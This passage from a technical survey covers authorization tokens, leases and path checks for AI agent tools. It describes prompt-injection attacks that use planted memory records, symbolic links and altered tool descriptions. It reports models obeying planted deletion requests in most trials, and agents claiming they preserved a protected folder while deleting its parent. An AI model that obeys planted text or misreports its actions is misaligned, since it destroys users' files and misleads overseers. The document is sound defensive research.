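| march.txt or april.txt | exactly march.txt | yes | yes |
| march.txt or april.txt | march.txt or may.txt | no | no |
| any value | march.txt or april.txt | yes | yes |
| anything except april.txt | exactly march.txt | yes | no |

The last refusal is a deliberate kind of error. The rules may reject a narrower constraint, but they must never accept a broader one.

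The same principle covers tools and argument names. A child token can drop tools but can't add them. Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, its child tokens must constrain exactly the same arguments, and the gate rejects calls that include an argument the token doesn't mention. Rejecting such calls would help with flaws like Cursor's, where the model widened the sandbox by filling in an optional working directory. The gate would refuse that call if the token constrained the command but didn't mention the directory, but would allow it if the token set no constraints on the tool.

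Niyikiza calls this comparison the new part of the design and says formal verification is still in progress. An automated search has found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values. That is good evidence for small cases, but it doesn't prove the rules correct in general.

The first version of the draft *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (Niyikiza, 2026), dated 16 March, contained a mistake that let a child token exceed its parent's permission. It allowed path patterns in which a star stood for any characters except a slash, so `/data/*` matched `/data/march.txt` but not `/data/reports/march.txt`. To decide whether a child pattern was narrower, the gate compared only the text before the star, and the draft gave `/data/reports/*` as a valid narrowing of `/data/*`. But the child pattern gave access to `/data/reports/march.txt`, which the parent pattern didn't. The June version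 removed patterns from the core constraint types.

### File paths in the latest draft

The core rules in the June version don't include path normalization, such as resolving "..". The core types compare a path as an ordinary value, and the draft's examples list complete file names. A gate that follows these rules refuses a harmless alternative spelling, such as /work/reports/./march.txt, if the token lists only /work/reports/march.txt.

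A list of files works when the issuer knows in advance what the agent will open. It is much less convenient for an agent that creates files, because the issuer would have to predict their names. A rule for a whole folder needs another constraint type, which somebody must define and register before gates can use it. A gate must refuse any type it doesn't recognize.

The draft includes an example of such a type, path_containment, but doesn't make it part of the standard. The example removes "." and ".." from the text of the path and then checks that the path lies in the given folder. The March version required only that the result "begin with" the folder's path, the same mistake as in Anthropic's Filesystem server. The June version compares whole folder names.

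The table shows what a gate would decide under each rule if the tokens and the proof of possession were valid. The list in the last column contains march.txt, draft.txt and april.txt, all in /work/reports.

| Request | March folder example | June folder example | June list of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a file in the folder | allow | allow | allow |
| B: climbs out with ".." | deny | deny | deny |
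| C: sibling folder | allow | deny | deny |
| D: link to /work/keys | allow | allow | deny |
| E: target swapped after the check | allow | allow | allow |
| F: allowed file, unwanted action | allow | allow | allow |

The list stops request D only because the issuer didn't include that path. If the issuer had listed /work/reports/latest.key, the link in request D2, the gate would have allowed the call and the tool would have followed the link.

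Neither version of the folder example mentions symbolic links. Both remove ".." and the directory name before it by editing the path as text, so they would accept /work/reports/archive/../march.txt. On Linux, that path leads outside the folder if archive is a symbolic link to a directory elsewhere. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for finding the correct file after the gate approves the call.

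A server can do that with openat2, but it has to start from the right folder. Suppose the first token allows /work/reports and a helper's token narrows this to /work/reports/archive, which is a symbolic link to /work/keys. The gate accepts the chain because the second path, as text, is inside the first. If the server then opens the folder in the last token and treats it as the boundary, it follows the link and gives the helper access to /work/keys. The server should instead open /work/reports from the first token and use openat2 to open "archive" beneath it, so that the kernel refuses when it reaches the link.

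## A signed deletion permit tested with three language models

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave three language models a working deletion tool guarded by an HMAC token and a path check. The token permitted deletion in one folder. The models' inputs contained planted instructions to delete files, sometimes inside that folder and sometimes outside it.

These results come from the corrected version of 20 October 2026. In the first version, the gate compared the token with a fixed folder name instead of the path in the model's call, and the tool deleted nothing, so the test could show little about paths. Leong also withdrew a statement that the code was public. The corrected version includes no code or data, and no other researcher has replicated the results.

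### The token and the gate's checks

The runtime, the program that runs the agent, checks the model's input and output. The input check applies to memory records, which are notes the agent keeps for later use. Each record has an HMAC tag that covers its content, source and time, among other fields. The runtime drops a record if its tag is wrong, if the record is more than 300 seconds old, or if the runtime has already accepted it.

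The output check uses the deletion token, which has six fields under a single HMAC tag:

- an identifier for the token
- the name of the tool it permits
- its scope, here the folder /workspace/temp
- the time of issue
- the expiry time
- the issuer

When the model calls the deletion tool, the gate works through these steps and refuses the call if any of them fails:

1. Confirm that the call names a path and that the runtime has issued a token.
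2. Recompute the HMAC tag and compare it with the one in the token.
3. Compare the tool in the token with the tool in the call.
4. Check that the token's scope covers the path in the call.
5. Check that the token has not expired.
6. Check that nobody has used the token before.

These tokens last 300 seconds and work only once, so they are leases in both senses. Unlike macaroons, they have no chain of tags, and their holders can't narrow what they permit.

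The model never sees the token. The runtime issues it before calling the model and looks it up when a deletion call arrives, so the model supplies only the tool name and the path. A document therefore can't trick the model into copying the token into a message or a file, and Niyikiza's concern about tokens that pass through the model's context doesn't apply.

Keeping the token out of the prompt also means enforcement doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In another design, Leong put the token in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, and told the model that dangerous calls required it, but a model can ignore that rule. In an earlier test of the token mechanism, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 each attempted the forbidden call in more than 99% of trials, and only the check outside the model stopped them.

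When the token is hidden, its HMAC tag adds little protection. The same program issues and checks the token, which never leaves that program, so an ordinary table entry would protect the files equally well. The tag would matter if one program issued tokens and another checked them.

### Nine scenarios on a real folder

Leong ran each of nine scenarios 50 times on GPT-5.1, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, for a total of 1,350 trials.

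| Scenario | What arrives | Deletion token |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged record | A record signed with the wrong key | none |
| 2. Altered record | A valid tag that belongs to different content | none |
| 3. Stale record | A genuine record, 400 seconds old | none |
| 4. Reused record | A genuine record the runtime has already accepted | none |
| 5. Unsigned text | Plain text with no tag | none |
| 6. Planted request | A validly signed record that asks for a deletion | none |
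| 7. Planted request with a token | The same kind of record | /workspace/temp |
| 8. Harmless request | A request to list or archive files | none |
| 9. Approved deletion | A deletion inside the scope that the owner wants | issued first |

In scenarios 6 and 7, a trusted program reads an attacker's text and signs it without checking the request it contains. The signature is genuine, so the record reaches the model. The sixteen planted texts in scenario 7 include targets inside the scope, targets outside it, paths with "..", and paths through a symbolic link in /workspace/temp that led to the project folder.

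In each trial that reached a model, the agent could make up to three model calls. If the gate refused a deletion, the model received the refusal and could try again. Leong compared the list of files before and after each trial, which would have revealed any deletion the gate failed to log. The file lists and the log agreed in all 600 trials that reached a model, with 151 permitted deletions and 151 changed folders.

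For step 4, the gate ran both a lexical check and a resolved check on every deletion attempt that had a path and a token. The tool acted on the resolved check's result. The program also logged the lexical result, making it possible to work out what the tool would have deleted under that weaker rule.

### What the gate stopped

The runtime rejected all 750 bad records in scenarios 1 to 5, each for the intended reason, which shows that the code applied the HMAC and freshness rules correctly to memory records. Those trials ended before any model call, so they did not test model behavior. No scenario tried a forged or altered deletion token.

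In scenario 6, the models attempted 123 deletions over 105 of the 150 trials, and the gate refused them all because no token existed. The results for scenario 7 depend on the path:

| Planted target | Trials | Deletion attempts | Lexical check | Resolved check | Matching request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope, named directly | 36 | 31, of which 3 had no path | deny | deny | none |
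| Path with ".." | 36 | 21 | deny | deny | B |
| Path through the link | 36 | 34 | allow | deny | D |
| Inside the scope | 42 | 41 | allow | allow; files deleted in 31 trials | F |

Excluding three calls without a path, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the scope, and none succeeded. For request B, either path check alone would have been enough to block these attempts.

The two checks give different results on request D. All 34 attempts named a path that was inside /workspace/temp when read as text, so the lexical check would have allowed every one. A tool that relied on that check would have deleted files outside the scope in 28 of the 36 trials, every one in which a model tried to delete something. Leong got this number by replaying the recorded calls, so it doesn't show what the models would have done after a successful deletion. On a separate set of nine fixed paths,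 the lexical check was wrong on both paths that used a link, and the resolved check was right on all nine.

If the 83 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.5%, but the attempts come from only sixteen texts and three models. A success rate is also an odd way to describe a fixed rule, because the resolved check will refuse these paths however often a model tries them. More trials with the same paths wouldn't show whether some other kind of path gets through.

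The test folder had one link, which pointed to a folder, so the trials don't cover links to files, chains of links, hard links or mounted folders. The four kinds of target also didn't include a sibling folder with a similar name, as in request C.

### Deletions the token allowed

When the planted text named a target inside /workspace/temp, the models deleted something there in 31 of 42 trials (74%). This is request F, which passed every step of the gate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each made such a deletion in all 14 of their trials, and Claude-Sonnet-5 did so in 3 of 14.

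Hiding the token doesn't help against request F, because the runtime supplies it for any deletion the model requests. Inside the folder, the token therefore acts as ambient authority, much like the license of Hardy's compiler.

The 74% applies to a setup in which the runtime gave the model the record labeled as a verified memory record, which may have made the models more likely to follow it. The label was accurate about the record's signature but not about whose wishes the record expressed.

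A planted request can work without claiming authority. In a different experiment by Leong, a memory record contained a casual message from a colleague asking for a directory to be cleared because it held only old scratch files. The system prompt didn't forbid deletion. All ten models tested called the deletion tool, eight of them in all 150 of their trials, and six followed this message more often than a forged notice that claimed high priority. A filter that looks for suspicious claims of authority would find little in such a message.

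A smaller scope limits how much request F can destroy. If the token had covered one file instead of a folder, the planted text could have caused only that file to be deleted. To issue such a token, the runtime would have to know which file the user wanted to delete before the model read anything untrusted.

### The cost to legitimate work

In scenario 9, the owner had approved the deletion, and the agent carried out at least part of it in 120 of 150 trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 48 of its 50 trials, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 47 and Claude-Sonnet-5 in 25.

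Most of Claude's failures happened because the test program limited each reply to 500 text tokens. When Leong repeated the test with the same limit, Claude succeeded in 26 of 50 trials, and the limit cut off at least one reply in 33 of the 50. With a limit of 4,096 text tokens, Claude succeeded in 49 trials, and the total for the three models rose to 144 of 150.

Unwanted deletions also rose with the higher limit. Claude followed the planted request in 8 of 14 trials instead of 3, bringing the total for the three models to 36 of 42. With so few trials, the increase could be due to chance, but truncated replies can make a model look both less useful and harder to attack than it is.

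A trial counted as a success after a single permitted deletion, even if other files remained. When Leong counted only trials in which the agent removed every file in the requested target, Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 40 of 50, GPT-5.1 completed 21 and Claude completed 17. Claude finished all 17 requests to clear a named cache and none of the 33 that covered a whole directory. The token may be part of the reason, because it worked only once and an agent that used it on one file had no token for the next.

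The short expiry time was also a drawback when a few model calls stalled for about ten minutes, because the token had expired by then. This happened in at most two trials in any run of approved deletions, so 300 seconds was long enough for nearly all of them. A slower model or a longer task would need a longer expiry time or a way to renew the token.

### Flaws and gaps around the checks

The freshness check for memory records originally had no lower limit. If *t* is the time in the record and *now* is the time on the runtime's clock, the old rule accepted a record when

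*now* − *t* ≤ 300 seconds.

A record dated 600 seconds in the future has an age of −600 seconds, which satisfies the rule. It would go on satisfying it for 900 seconds, three times as long as intended. The repaired rule is

−5 ≤ *now* − *t* ≤ 300 seconds,

where the five seconds allow for small differences between clocks. Exploiting the flaw required the signing key or the help of a program that had it, because the HMAC tag covers the time. A lease that stored only its time of issue could have the same flaw. The deletion token in this experiment has an explicit expiry time instead.

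Leong found the flaw with a set of 473 attack cases, but only 33 of them checked what the code decided. The other 440 never reached the gate, and the program recorded them as blocked because no valid token existed. Twelve of the 33 were disguised paths. The test originally judged these twelve by the gate's own rule, so it could not have reported an escape. The corrected test treats all twelve as outside the scope, and the gate still rejects them.

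The tool for listing files didn't check paths. It passed the model's path straight to the operating system, so the model could have listed any folder the program could read. Comparing the files before and after a trial wouldn't show whether it had, because listing a folder changes nothing. The finding that the agents stayed within the token's scope therefore applies only to deletion.

Gemini-2.5-Pro also made three calls to a code-execution tool that was not on the gate's list of privileged tools. The test program returned a dummy result without running any code. In a real deployment, a tool like that could delete files without a token.

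Request E remains open. The gate resolves the path before the tool deletes anything, and Leong did not test what happens if the folder changes between those two steps. On Linux, deleting through a folder handle from openat2 would close this gap.

Leong describes the experiment as a test of whether the checks work correctly, not of how well they withstand an attacker who adapts. Rewording the planted text can't make a wrong HMAC tag match or move a path into the scope, although an attacker could look for a kind of path that the check mishandles. But wording does matter for request F, where the only remaining obstacle is whether the model is willing to go along. Elsewhere in the paper, a language model that kept rewriting its attack got past the strongest prompt-based defence on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 queries. The 31 of 42 result came from fixed texts, so a persistent attacker might do better.

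### Deleting a folder by deleting its parent

Another experiment in the same paper shows how path rules can fail when applied to deletion. Leong gave 29 models a tool that deletes everything in a directory, along with a stored instruction to preserve /workspace/project. The models then received a forged record containing a cleanup request that didn't name a directory.

The original scoring rule counted a violation only if the directory in the call contained the text "/workspace/project". The average violation rate under that rule was 1.2% over 14,294 trials. But most of the harmful calls named the parent folder, /workspace, and deleting everything there would remove the project too. Including such calls raised the average to 12.9%. Leong chose the wider rule after seeing the data. The tool only simulated deletion, so the figure reflects calls rather than lost files.

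A rule that protects a folder has to look in both directions. Let *P* be the protected folder and *q* the folder that a call would delete with all its contents. The call damages *P* if

*q* is inside *P*, or *P* is inside *q*, or *q* = *P*.

A deny rule for reading a file needs only the first and last conditions. A developer who reused that rule for deletion would allow the parent folder to be deleted. An allow rule doesn't have this problem, because a parent is never inside its own subfolder. For example, a token for /workspace/temp wouldn't permit deleting /workspace.

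The models' own reports would not have been a reliable warning. Two other models read what the agents wrote in the trials that the narrow rule missed. In 62% of the trials that both scored, both found that the agent reported a deletion but also said or implied that it had preserved the protected folder.

### A sample policy with a prefix test and a token

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 50 papers, most of them on agent security. None of the ten benchmarks they examined measured whether an agent's tool use exceeded its declared scope. They recommend checking each call against a token with a limited scope and lifetime, and an appendix has a sample policy that does this for a file server. They call the sample illustrative and warn that it isn't ready for deployment.

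The policy makes these checks on every call:

1. The path must start with "./workspace/".
2. The path must not contain a ".." sequence.
3. The token must be valid and unexpired, and its scope must include the path.
4. If the tool changes files, the token must permit writing.
5. If the tool changes files and the file at that path is larger than 10 megabytes, the user must approve. The policy refuses the call if no answer comes within 30 seconds.

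It also writes each decision to a log, with a hash of the token and the step of the agent's plan that led to the call.

The table applies the policy to requests A to F, with ./workspace in place of /work/reports. It assumes the agent has a valid token for the whole folder and the scope test compares text. The sample file server has no deletion tool, so request F overwrites the file instead.

| Request | Path in the call | Policy | Right decision? |
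|---|---|---|---|
| A: a file in the folder | ./workspace/march.txt | allow | yes |
| B: climbs out with ".." | ./workspace/../payroll.txt | deny | yes |
| C: sibling folder | ./workspace-old/march.txt | deny | yes |
| D: link to another folder | ./workspace/archive/signing.key | allow | no |
| E: target swapped after the check | ./workspace/draft.txt | allow | no |
| F: allowed file, unwanted action | ./workspace/april.txt | allow | no |

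The policy handles C correctly because "./workspace/" ends in a slash, which the old Filesystem server's comparison lacked. It handles B correctly because of the filter, but the filter can also refuse harmless files. If it rejects any path containing two consecutive dots, it blocks a file named draft..final.txt.

For D, the policy is as weak as Leong's lexical check. Chen and colleagues write that the scope field would prevent path traversal out of the project folder, for example to read cloud credentials. It would stop a path with "..", but a link inside the folder could still lead to the credentials. The policy doesn't define when a scope "includes" a path, so a developer could fix D without changing the policy's wording by making that test follow links. E would still need a check made while opening the file.

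The approval rule doesn't catch F either, because it checks the size of the file already at the path, and april.txt is small. According to the accompanying description, the server limits new content to about a million characters, so only replacing a file that is already large can trigger a request for approval. A file's size doesn't indicate whether the user wants the change. The log could help show afterwards which step of the plan overwrote the file.

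Two details of the lease would also need attention before anyone used the sample. The server's description sets the token's lifetime at 3,600 seconds, but the policy checks whether the lifetime is greater than the current time. Computers usually store the current time as a much larger number of seconds, so a program that compared the two directly would treat every token as expired and refuse even request A. The description also limits a token to 100 uses, but no line of the policy counts them, unless the test for a valid token does.

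Chen and colleagues use the agent OpenClaw as their main example, and its real path check also mishandled links. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026), if a link inside the workspace pointed to a file outside it that did not exist yet, the first write through the link passed the check and created the file. The sample policy would allow the same write, because the link's own path contains nothing suspicious.

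## ACLE-MCP and leases checked just before a tool runs

The expiring tokens in Leong's experiment and in Chen and colleagues' sample policy are leases. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for a different purpose, keeping copies of shared files up to date. A workstation that fetched a file from a server also received a lease on it, for example for 10 seconds. Until the lease expired, the workstation could reread its copy without contacting the server, and the server blocked changes to the file unless the workstation approved them. If the workstation crashed, the server could allow changes once the lease expired.

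A longer lease needs fewer renewals but means a longer wait after a crash. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, each renewal covers an average of 1 + *Rt* reads, so renewal traffic is 1/(1 + *Rt*) of what it would be if the workstation asked before every read. At the rate Gray and Cheriton measured, 0.864 reads a second, a 10-second lease cuts this traffic to about 10%. A longer lease could save only part of that remaining tenth, so they considered 10 seconds a good choice.

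A long lease for an agent is riskier because a stolen or withdrawn permission may keep working until the lease expires.

### What an ACLE-MCP lease covers

A token can be valid even though the server that receives it no longer runs the software the user meant to trust. The operator of a remote MCP server may have rolled back to a vulnerable version since the agent connected, or an attacker may have replaced the program. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a server-side gate that checks both the program and the permission just before a protected tool runs.

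A service called the Verifier examines evidence about the program, such as measurements of its software and configuration, and signs a dated appraisal. A lease issuer combines the appraisal with the user's OAuth authorization and the limits of the requested call.

Suppose a user wants a summary of the reports in /work/reports on a remote file server, which has a tool named summarize_folder. The lease for that call might contain:

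| What the lease fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | the agent's public key |
| Server program | the version the Verifier appraised |
| Tool and operation | summarize_folder, reading only |
| Object | /work/reports |
| Parameter limits | at most 20 files |
| Side effects | none |
| Other services the tool may contact | none |
| Expiry | 14:05 |

The agent's side and the server's operator each have a policy, and the issuer grants only what both allow. A low-risk read can use ordinary OAuth if both policies permit it. High-risk calls need a more recent appraisal and a shorter or single-use lease.

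### The gate's checks in order

The call arrives at 14:03. The gate works through these steps and refuses the call if a check fails:

1. Validate the OAuth token and confirm that it is meant for this server.
2. Check the lease's issuer, signature, intended server, expiry time and policy versions.
3. Confirm that the sender has the private key matching the public key in the lease.
4. Confirm that the appraisal names the program in the lease and is recent enough.
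5. Refuse any reuse that the lease forbids, including use at the wrong point in a series of calls.
6. Compare the tool, operation, folder, parameters, side effects and other services with the lease.
7. Run the tool. If the lease requires a receipt, which is a record of what the tool did, check that too.
8. Mark a single-use lease as consumed.

A copied lease fails at step 3, and a call to summarize /work/keys fails at step 6.

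If a gate follows this order literally, two copies of a call that arrive together could both pass step 5 before the gate marks the lease as used in step 8, so a single-use lease would work twice. Elsewhere in the paper, Ding and colleagues say the gate consumes the lease before the tool runs. That is safer, provided the gate checks and marks the lease in one indivisible operation. The paper's tests of individual checks sent one call at a time, so they would not have exposed this problem.

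Step 6 sees only the folder's name, so the tool still has to check every file as it opens it, for example with openat2.

### Five designs compared

Ding and colleagues compared five designs on four ordinary tasks and six kinds of misuse, running each one ten times. All five designs completed every ordinary task. The last column gives the time within which 95% of ordinary calls finished.

| Design | What it checks | Misuse blocked | Time |
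|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | access to the server | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Appraisal at connection | access, and the program once | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Plain capability | a short-lived token with limits on the request | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| Stateful policy | the request, the order of steps and other services | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | all of the checks above, before each protected call | 100% | 15.34 ms |

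Each design blocked either all ten attempts at a given kind of misuse or none, so 67% means four of the six kinds. The plain capability stopped calls to the wrong tool, calls in the wrong order, reuse of a permission for another step, and downgraded or repeated calls. It missed step injection, in which an attacker inserts a call into an approved series, and streaming semantic mutation, in which the meaning of a call changes while data is streaming.

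The stateful policy caught step injection without appraising the program because it tracked the steps. A capability server that also tracked steps would probably block 83% too. In this test, the stateful policy and the full design had different results only for streaming semantic mutation.

The full design took 3.14 milliseconds (25.7%) longer than OAuth alone. Each figure comes from 40 calls, so it depends on the slowest two or three. Two designs that checked more than OAuth alone were slightly faster, which suggests that differences of about a millisecond are noise. The simulated Verifier reused recent results, and appraising a program on real hardware could take much longer.

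### Removing checks and relaxing freshness

In a separate test, the full design blocked all 190 attack attempts. When Ding and colleagues removed the sender proof, 20 attempts succeeded, using replayed tokens and leases copied from another client. Removing the freshness check let another 20 through, using old appraisals and programs that had changed since their appraisal. Removing the limits on other services let 30 through, and removing receipts let 40 through.

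Each scenario ran ten times, so 20 successes mean that two scenarios depended on that check. These numbers don't rank the checks by importance.

Ding and colleagues also varied how old an appraisal could be. If *a* is the time of the appraisal and *w* the maximum age, the gate accepts it when

*now* − *a* ≤ *w*.

With *w* at 50 milliseconds, the gate blocked every attack in which the program changed between appraisal and call. It blocked 60% of them at 500 milliseconds and none at 5,000. The test varied *w*, not the lease's own expiry time.

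An attack succeeds whenever the call arrives before the appraisal expires. Even the 50-millisecond limit would allow a program replaced 10 milliseconds after its appraisal if the call came 10 milliseconds later. That limit therefore blocked every attack only because of the delays in the test. For high-risk calls, Ding and colleagues recommend short limits, single-use leases or cancelling the appraisal as soon as the program changes.

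In their main tests, Ding and colleagues simulated OAuth, the appraisal and the sender proof, and wrote the attacks themselves. They also connected the gate to a real authorization server and the official MCP Python toolkit. This showed that the parts work together but did not test how well they resist attack. The design requires that protected tools be reachable only through the gate.

ACLE-MCP also leaves prompt injection out of scope. The agent's software works out a lease's limits from the call the model has chosen, so if text in a report leads the model to choose a different folder, the lease will allow that call unless one of the two policies forbids it.

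### Counted tokens in SafeHarness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of defences built into the program that runs an agent. At the start of a session, this program issues a token for each available tool. By default, each token lasts 600 seconds and allows 50 successful calls. The program also sorts tools into five risk levels. If it detects an attack, it disables the tools at the most dangerous level first, even if their tokens are still valid, and restores a level after five safe actions in a row.

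SafeHarness also uses HMAC tags to protect the tool descriptions. A model reads these descriptions to choose a tool, so an attacker who alters one can insert an instruction, such as one to copy every email to an outside address. SafeHarness computes a tag when a tool is registered and checks it before each call. A description that was malicious at registration gets a valid tag and passes the check. The check also runs after the model has read the descriptions, so an altered description of one tool could lead the model to call a different tool whose description is unaltered. Other layers of SafeHarness would then have to catch that call.

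The tokens cover tools, not folders. A separate rule normalizes each path and rejects it if it contains ".." or is on a deny list. Request C, for the sibling folder, passes unless that folder is on the list. Request D also passes unless normalization follows links, and Lin and colleagues don't say whether it does. The order of the steps matters too, because a program that resolves each ".." before checking for one would find nothing wrong with request B.

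In one set of tests, attacks using altered tool descriptions and a misleading hint in the task succeeded in 50% of unprotected trials and 27.5% of trials with SafeHarness. The unprotected agent also behaved unsafely in 47.7% of judged trials without any attack, so some of the apparent successes were probably ordinary unsafe behaviour. The tests provide little evidence about counted tokens, because all the defences ran together and the agent, which took at most five steps, could not have reached the 50-call limit.

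### When to limit time and when to limit uses

Suppose a user withdraws a permission but the gate doesn't find out. If the token has *n* uses and *T* seconds left, and the agent makes *v* calls a second, the agent can still make at most

min(*n*, *vT*)

calls. The use count matters more for a fast agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a sales agent that makes 100 calls in each unit of time. After the user withdrew permission, a lease of 60 units let through 6,000 calls, while a limit of 50 uses let through 50. Both numbers follow directly from the formula, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how real agents behave.

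The time limit matters more for a slow agent or a forgotten token. Without one, an agent that makes one call a day would take seven weeks to use up 50 calls, and a stolen copy of its token could work throughout. With SafeHarness's defaults, an agent reaches the call limit before the time limit if it calls a tool more often than once every 12 seconds.

A use count can also stop an attack that repeats a permitted action. In *CreepScope* (2026), planted text led a small model to try to send a second message. The message went out in all nine runs with longer-lasting permissions but was blocked in all three runs with a lease for each step. Those three runs followed the same sequence of actions, so they count as one case. If the attacker's call had come first, it could have used up the lease and blocked the user's own message.

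Neither limit measures harm. One call can delete a whole folder in less than a second.

### Counting uses across copies and retries

As with macaroons, something other than the token has to count its uses. In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues have each credential name a service, called a ratifier, to do this. They also want to avoid using up a credential when the action can't go ahead because another permission is missing.

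Counting the uses of each token still doesn't enforce a one-time approval if the issuer will replace a used token. Suppose an agent has approval to delete april.txt once. The deletion works, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again and receives a new single-use token. If the user has saved a new april.txt by then, the agent deletes that too.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested how often agents propose an equivalent call again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. Agents did so in 39.8% of 10,152 such runs. The rate was 58% when the reply was lost and 46% after a timeout.

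The CapLease system keeps a lasting record of the action and the user's confirmation. A repeated request is matched to that record and creates no new permission. For a single-use approval, the record changes from "issued" to "prepared" before the tool runs, and to "committed" afterwards. Only one request can change the record to "prepared", which prevents the double use that ACLE-MCP's listed order of steps would allow.

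A server that kept the same records but didn't send out their contents as a token gave equal protection, so the protection comes from the records. If the program crashes after deleting a file but before writing the "committed" entry, the tool must also recognize the retry and return the old result. Ordinary file deletion doesn't do this, so the tool server would have to remember which requests it has completed.

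The record must also treat two descriptions of the same action as equivalent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a simpler comparison missed 13.9% of equivalent calls, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9%. For a file tool, those rules would have to match paths that reach the same file through ".." or a link.

### How long a lease should last

A lease must outlast the normal delay between its issue and its use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested single-use grants with 16 workers sharing one client process. Almost every grant that lasted 100 milliseconds expired unused, because the median delay was 342 milliseconds. In later tests on cloud machines, with a separate process for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% of calls on separate targets succeeded with 100-millisecond grants. Longer grants lost fewer calls but could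 also remain usable for longer after the user withdrew permission.

The maximum length of a lease can depend on risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) divides 60 minutes by a weight for each kind of access, so a read lease can last up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20. The agent can give up a lease early if it finishes sooner.

A fixed time limit rarely matches the length of a task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may outlast the task or expire in the middle of it. Users who are asked for approval too often get tired and tend to choose a broad "remember my approval" option. Surapani and colleagues suggest combining time limits with use limits and cancelling permissions when certain events occur.

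Work that has already started may continue after a lease expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have used a credential to start a background job or obtain another token, and revoking the credential doesn't necessarily stop the job or invalidate the new token. The tool server must also close any file handles it opened under the lease, or they will keep working.

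## Agent frameworks that check the tool but not its arguments

An ACLE-MCP lease limits the folder and parameters of each call, but only if a developer has put a gate in front of the tool. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes calls from the model to the tools and returns the results. If the developer adds no gate, the framework's default checks may be the only ones.

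### A listed tool and an authorized call

A developer gives the framework a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its arguments and their types. When the model calls a tool, the framework finds it by name, checks that the arguments fit the schema and runs the tool.

Suppose the list of allowed tools includes read_file, and its schema requires only that the path be text. Calls to read /work/reports/march.txt and /work/keys/signing.key both pass, because each names a listed tool and gives a text path. The call for the signing key doesn't need ".." or a link to pass.

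Let *T* be the set of listed tools. A framework that checks only the list and the schema allows a call to tool *t* with arguments *a* if

*t* ∈ *T* and *a* fits the schema of *t*.

A gate that authorizes each call needs a policy *P*, a set of permitted combinations of tool and arguments. It allows the call only if

(*t*, *a*) ∈ *P*.

The list is still useful because leaving out a deletion tool stops the agent from calling one. But once read_file is on the list, the agent can read any file that the process running the tool can open, which is ambient authority again.

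CrewAI is a framework for teams of agents. In May 2026, its *File Read* described a tool that could read any file whose path the agent knew or learned, and described no way to limit the tool to a folder. Langroid, another framework, had a folder setting that its file tools appeared to treat as a boundary. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50181*, the tools only made that folder their working directory and then opened whatever path they received, so a path with ".." could reach files outside it. Langroid 0.64.0 fixed this.

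### What two audits ran and what they read

Two audits in 2026 examined what popular frameworks do beyond checking the list. The first, from June, covers LangChain and LangGraph, which are related frameworks for building agents; LlamaIndex, which connects models to documents and other data; and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. By default, none of them checked the values in each call and refused calls that failed the check. The audit comes with a gate called ScopeGate that adds this check.

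The second audit covers LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen (another framework for teams of agents) and MCP's authorization rules. It examines whether an agent could exceed the authority it was given if planted text took complete control of it. Three of the four had nothing built in to prevent this, and the other had only partial protection. The audit comes with a broker, a service that issues and checks tokens for agents.

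| Framework | Audit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | ScopeGate | Ran a forbidden payout; read the source code |
| LlamaIndex | ScopeGate | Ran a companion demonstration; read the source code |
| Stripe's toolkit | ScopeGate | Read the source code |
| LangGraph | both | ScopeGate audit read the source code; broker audit ran code |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | broker | Read the code |
| MCP authorization | broker | Read the specification |

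The clearest evidence is a test in the June audit, which sent an unauthorized payout through LangChain's normal route for tool calls. A simulated payment service carried it out, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. Reading code can show that one version of a library has no check, but another program may have one. For example, the June audit didn't examine the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server, so that server may refuse calls that the toolkit lets through.

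For MCP, the finding agrees with Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which points out that the protocol has no built-in policy check before a call runs. The specification calls for servers to control access but leaves the method to them. A 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote servers found that more than 40% offered their tools without authenticating callers.

The June audit describes its findings as candidates for hardening and doesn't claim that any is a vulnerability. Framework developers can reasonably say that they can't ship a finished policy because they don't know which accounts an agent should pay or which folders it should read. The person building the agent has to decide that. But the framework could still refuse to run a sensitive tool until that person supplies a policy, instead of running it without one. For files, a framework can also choose a reasonable default folder, as CrewAI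 now does.

### How the defaults have changed

CrewAI's file-reading tool now accepts a path from the model only if it leads inside a base folder, which by default is the folder the program is running in. According to CrewAI, the tool resolves ".." and symbolic links before it checks the path, which stops requests B, C and D. A developer can also name one file outside the base folder when creating the tool, without exposing the files beside it. If someone starts an agent in their home folder and keeps the default, the agent can still read everything there.

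The file-writing tool has a similar limit. CrewAI acknowledges that the model could previously supply an absolute folder path and write anywhere the process had permission.

CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes a CrewAI tool that loaded JSON files without checking their paths. CrewAI responded in May that it had added shared path validation to more than 20 tools. These changes followed a report by Yarden Porat, who also reported the missing repository check in Anthropic's Git server. An environment variable can turn the validation off, but only for every CrewAI tool in the process at once, and it also removes protections on tools that fetch web pages.

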